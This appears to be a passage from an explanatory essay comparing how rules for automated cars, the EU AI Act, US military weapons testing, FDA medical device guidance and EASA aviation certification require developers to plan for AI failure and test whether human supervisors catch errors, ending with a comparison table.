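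An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 200 metres in that time, so it has to detect a problem at least that far ahead or handle it without the driver. The driver facing the broken-down lorry in the earlier example had only 3.75 seconds, which is why a handover is a poor response to a hazard the car has just detected.

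What counts as being ready to take over is still in dispute. In September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, proposed changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. A user would count as "suitably engaged" only if they were physically able to work the controls and had responded appropriately to the handover. The car could also consider glances at several relevant places, such as the mirrors, instead of just one.

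Prompting the driver to respond is the most important of these changes because it gives better evidence of readiness than tracking their eyes with a camera. But one touch of the wheel doesn't show that the driver has understood why they need to intervene.

The group also proposed rules for the handover. The car would give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and strengthen the warning if the driver was slow to react. It would switch off any film or game that it had allowed only because it was driving. It would reduce its control gradually as the driver took over, and increase it again if the car became unsafe. If the time for the handover ran out, or was too short from the start, the car would go to a mitigated risk condition instead of handing control to someone who wasn't ready.

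Testers can check most of this on a track with one employee in the driver's seat. Such a test doesn't show how many ordinary drivers will respond in time, and the rules don't set a minimum share who must. The manufacturer decides how to show that the handover is safe. If six of 20 drivers never responded, the manufacturer could argue that the automatic stop protects them, and it would be right as long as the stop was safe.

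Where the car stops therefore matters a great deal, and the rules on this are the least settled. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed in April that every car leaving its approved conditions must aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not it has a fallback user. In July, the drafting group removed wording about the choice of location from its guidance on failures to reach a mitigated risk condition. It postponed dealing with cases in which a badly chosen stop contributes to a collision. Canada then asked for a rule requiring the car to select a suitable mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it.

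Britain asked what cars should do when expected help from remote staff doesn't arrive, and suggested that this might need new requirements. San Francisco's experience in December 2025 suggests that it does. A rule could require a manufacturer to test its fleet with the remote staff unavailable and report how many cars blocked a road. The group working on all these questions has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

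### Cars whose drivers must keep watching

The new UN rules for self-driving cars don't cover assisted driving, as CTV News reports in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Assisted driving, where the car steers itself while a driver watches, is the best-known kind of supervised system. UN Regulation No. 171 covers it instead. In the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, drivers always remain responsible and must "permanently monitor" both their surroundings and the system.

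The main safeguard is that the driver must stay "visually engaged". ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* objects that people pay less attention as a system improves. Frank Mütze, ETSC's automation specialist, calls it "a recipe for disaster" to ask a driver to watch a complex machine for a long time and then step in within a split second. The evidence on people who only watch a machine supports his concern about attention, but it doesn't show that disaster is the usual result. Requiring cars to check where drivers are looking, which Uber's car in Tempe did not do, is better than having no rule.

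ETSC also asks why regulators are expanding assisted driving while they write rules for automated cars. Its *Briefing* warns that the two may seem nearly identical from the driver's seat, although the driver is responsible in an assisted car and the system is responsible in an automated one. The difference in the rules also creates an awkward incentive. A manufacturer that can't make a convincing safety case for an automated car might be able to sell much the same technology as assistance, leaving the driver responsible for its mistakes.

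EU governments may vote on Tesla's supervised driving system on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla used to call the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. Testing such a system with drivers who have used it for months would be more useful than measuring again how well the car drives.

The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. NHTSA has begun to update its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. Possible chapters of the updated guidance include remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and the design of controls and displays.

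### The EU AI Act: aware of bias, or able to resist it?

The EU's AI Act applies across industries. Its strictest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine, hiring, education and credit. As adopted in 2024, it exempts purely military systems and leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own regulators, who must take its requirements into account when they write new rules.

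Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and overrule it. The system must have a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

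Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people. It gives backups and fail-safe plans as examples of how to achieve this. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy.

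Neither article answers the three questions clearly. Developers must prepare for failure and people must be able to step in, but neither requirement has a pass mark. There is also no set test of whether a developer has prepared, and the Act doesn't say that anyone has to observe people trying to step in.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that supervisors can "remain aware" of automation bias, but the trial with physicians trained in AI literacy showed that awareness is a weak protection. A hospital could satisfy the clause with a half-hour course and still have doctors who approve nearly every wrong reading.

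Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reported that European and international standards bodies were still working on them. The European standards were due in 2025 but ran late. Under the Act, duties for most high-risk uses were to begin in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025, partly because the standards were late, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

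### Checklists or experiments?

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check human oversight, with many possible combinations in between. One is for an auditor to use a checklist, which covers items such as whether the supervisors have been told about automation bias, whether they have been trained, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but every answer can be yes even if the supervisors miss most errors.

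The alternative is an experiment in which people oversee the system for a set period. Researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, step in when they should and correct the machine accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by giving two groups different explanations of the AI's output. An experiment can show whether oversight works, but it takes people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. For some requirements, such as fairness, researchers don't agree on what a right answer would be.

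Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible. Small companies may instead give up on using AI, because they can't afford a compliance department and don't know whether they are within the law.

As one compromise, they suggest starting with the checklist and running an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. Uber could have ticked every box in 2018, because its driver was trained and could brake at any moment. It would be better to decide by how much harm a missed error could do. A tool that sorts job applications for a second reader might need only a checklist, while one that reads cancer scans should require an experiment.

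The experiment can be small, as in the imaginary hospital, which tested its doctors with only 29 planted errors. A standard could require developers to report how many errors they planted, how many the supervisors caught and how many correct outputs they rejected, without setting the same pass mark for every use. A regulator would learn much more from those three numbers than from a record that the supervisors had taken a course. Customers could share the cost if the vendor ran the experiment at several hospitals, though each hospital would still need a smaller check of its own staff.

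### Armed forces: typical users, by law

The US military answers the question about supervisors most clearly. US law defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". A major weapons programme can't move to full production without such a test, and testing by the manufacturer's engineers or of the software alone doesn't meet the requirement.

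The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, calls for realistic testing against opponents who adapt, and for designs that reduce both the likelihood and the consequences of failures. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or request input from its operator before continuing. This comes close to a legal definition of graceful failure, since it requires a safer state or a request for help. A request is useful only if the operator has time to answer.

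Two documents from 2024 deal with AI more directly. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issued guidance on what to consider when planning tests of how people work with AI-enabled systems. In December, the operational testing office issued a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which filled a gap that the National Academies had criticised in 2023. Neither document sets a common pass mark. The operational testing office judges for each programme whether the testing was adequate and the system effective and suitable.

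There are now fewer people to make those judgements. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The armed services still run their own tests, but the office exists to give Congress and the Pentagon's leaders an independent view. With half the staff, it can examine fewer test plans closely, and better instructions will help less if it lacks the time to check whether testers followed them.

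### Medicine: at least 15 users

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance on human factors applies to medical devices that could cause serious harm if used incorrectly. It recommends that the manufacturer watch at least 15 people from each group of users carry out the critical tasks under realistic conditions, so a device for nurses and patients would need at least 30 people. The manufacturer must find out why each mistake happened and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the guidance doesn't set an acceptable number of mistakes.

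Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If one nurse in five misreads a warning, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of 15 will do so during the test. If one in 100 misreads it, the chance is only 14 percent.

The FDA's second question is whether the device improves medical decisions. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, its guidance describes studies in which doctors read the same cases with and without the software. These joint tests include whatever errors the software makes on those cases. The FDA could learn more with little extra effort by asking manufacturers to report separately how doctors did when the software was wrong.

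In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten nonbinding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One of them is to focus on how the person and the AI perform together instead of on the model alone.

US law also exempts some software from these checks. Since 2016, a program that gives a doctor recommendations has not counted as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the reasons for them and doesn't have to rely mainly on the program. Software that analyses medical images isn't exempt. The exemption depends on people checking recommendations when they can, but annotations didn't protect participants in the intensive care study from bad predictions. Letting people review an AI's reasons is a weak substitute for testing it when its errors are hard to spot.

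Medicine and other safety-critical fields also rely on technical standards. The National Academies list ISO 14971 for managing the risks of medical devices and IEC 62304 for their software. They want such standards aligned with general rules like the AI Act. Otherwise, a hospital tool could need two sets of paperwork for the same hazard, and neither would necessarily include a test with doctors.

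### Aviation: one in a billion, except for the pilot

Aviation has the strictest safety threshold. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, requires catastrophic failures in large aircraft to be extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The aircraft must also warn the crew of unsafe conditions so that they can act. Manufacturers must show that trained pilots can use the equipment safely and, as far as practicable, manage their own mistakes with it. They usually do this partly through evaluations with pilots.

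The number applies to the equipment, though, and there is no similar figure for how often pilots must respond correctly. Engineers may count on a pilot to correct a failure if the cockpit makes it clear and the correction takes no exceptional skill. This is reasonable for a simple fault with one warning light, but dangerous if nobody tests how pilots respond to the failure as it would really occur.

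That happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator when the aircraft pushed its own nose down, but the NTSB reported in 2019 that these tests had not simulated the faulty sensor reading that could cause this. In the two crashes, the sensor fault also caused several other alerts, and the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed they would.

EASA has been extending its approach to cover machine learning. A 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and includes objectives for how people understand the system and deal with errors. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on AI in aviation. The billion-hour figure will be hard to apply to neural networks, since nobody can show by testing alone that one fails so rarely.

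Developers in all these fields are expected to plan for failure, and most fields have some way to involve users in testing. None of the rules described here sets a common figure for how often supervisors must catch the AI's errors.

| Field | Must developers test failure? | Must real supervisors take part? | Is there a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cars (UN rules) | Yes, but the manufacturer chooses which failures and how | The manufacturer decides how to show that a handover is safe | As safe as a competent and careful driver, with no figure |
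| High-risk AI (EU AI Act) | The system must be resilient to faults, but there is no set test | People must be able to oversee it, but there is no set test | No |
| US military | Yes, for autonomous weapons | Yes, typical users, for major programmes | No common figure; the testing office judges each programme |
| US medical devices | Mistakes in use, where they could cause serious harm | Usually, at least 15 from each group of users | No common figure |
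| Large aircraft (EASA) | Yes, by analysis and test | Usually, in evaluations with pilots | About one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours; no figure for pilots' responses |
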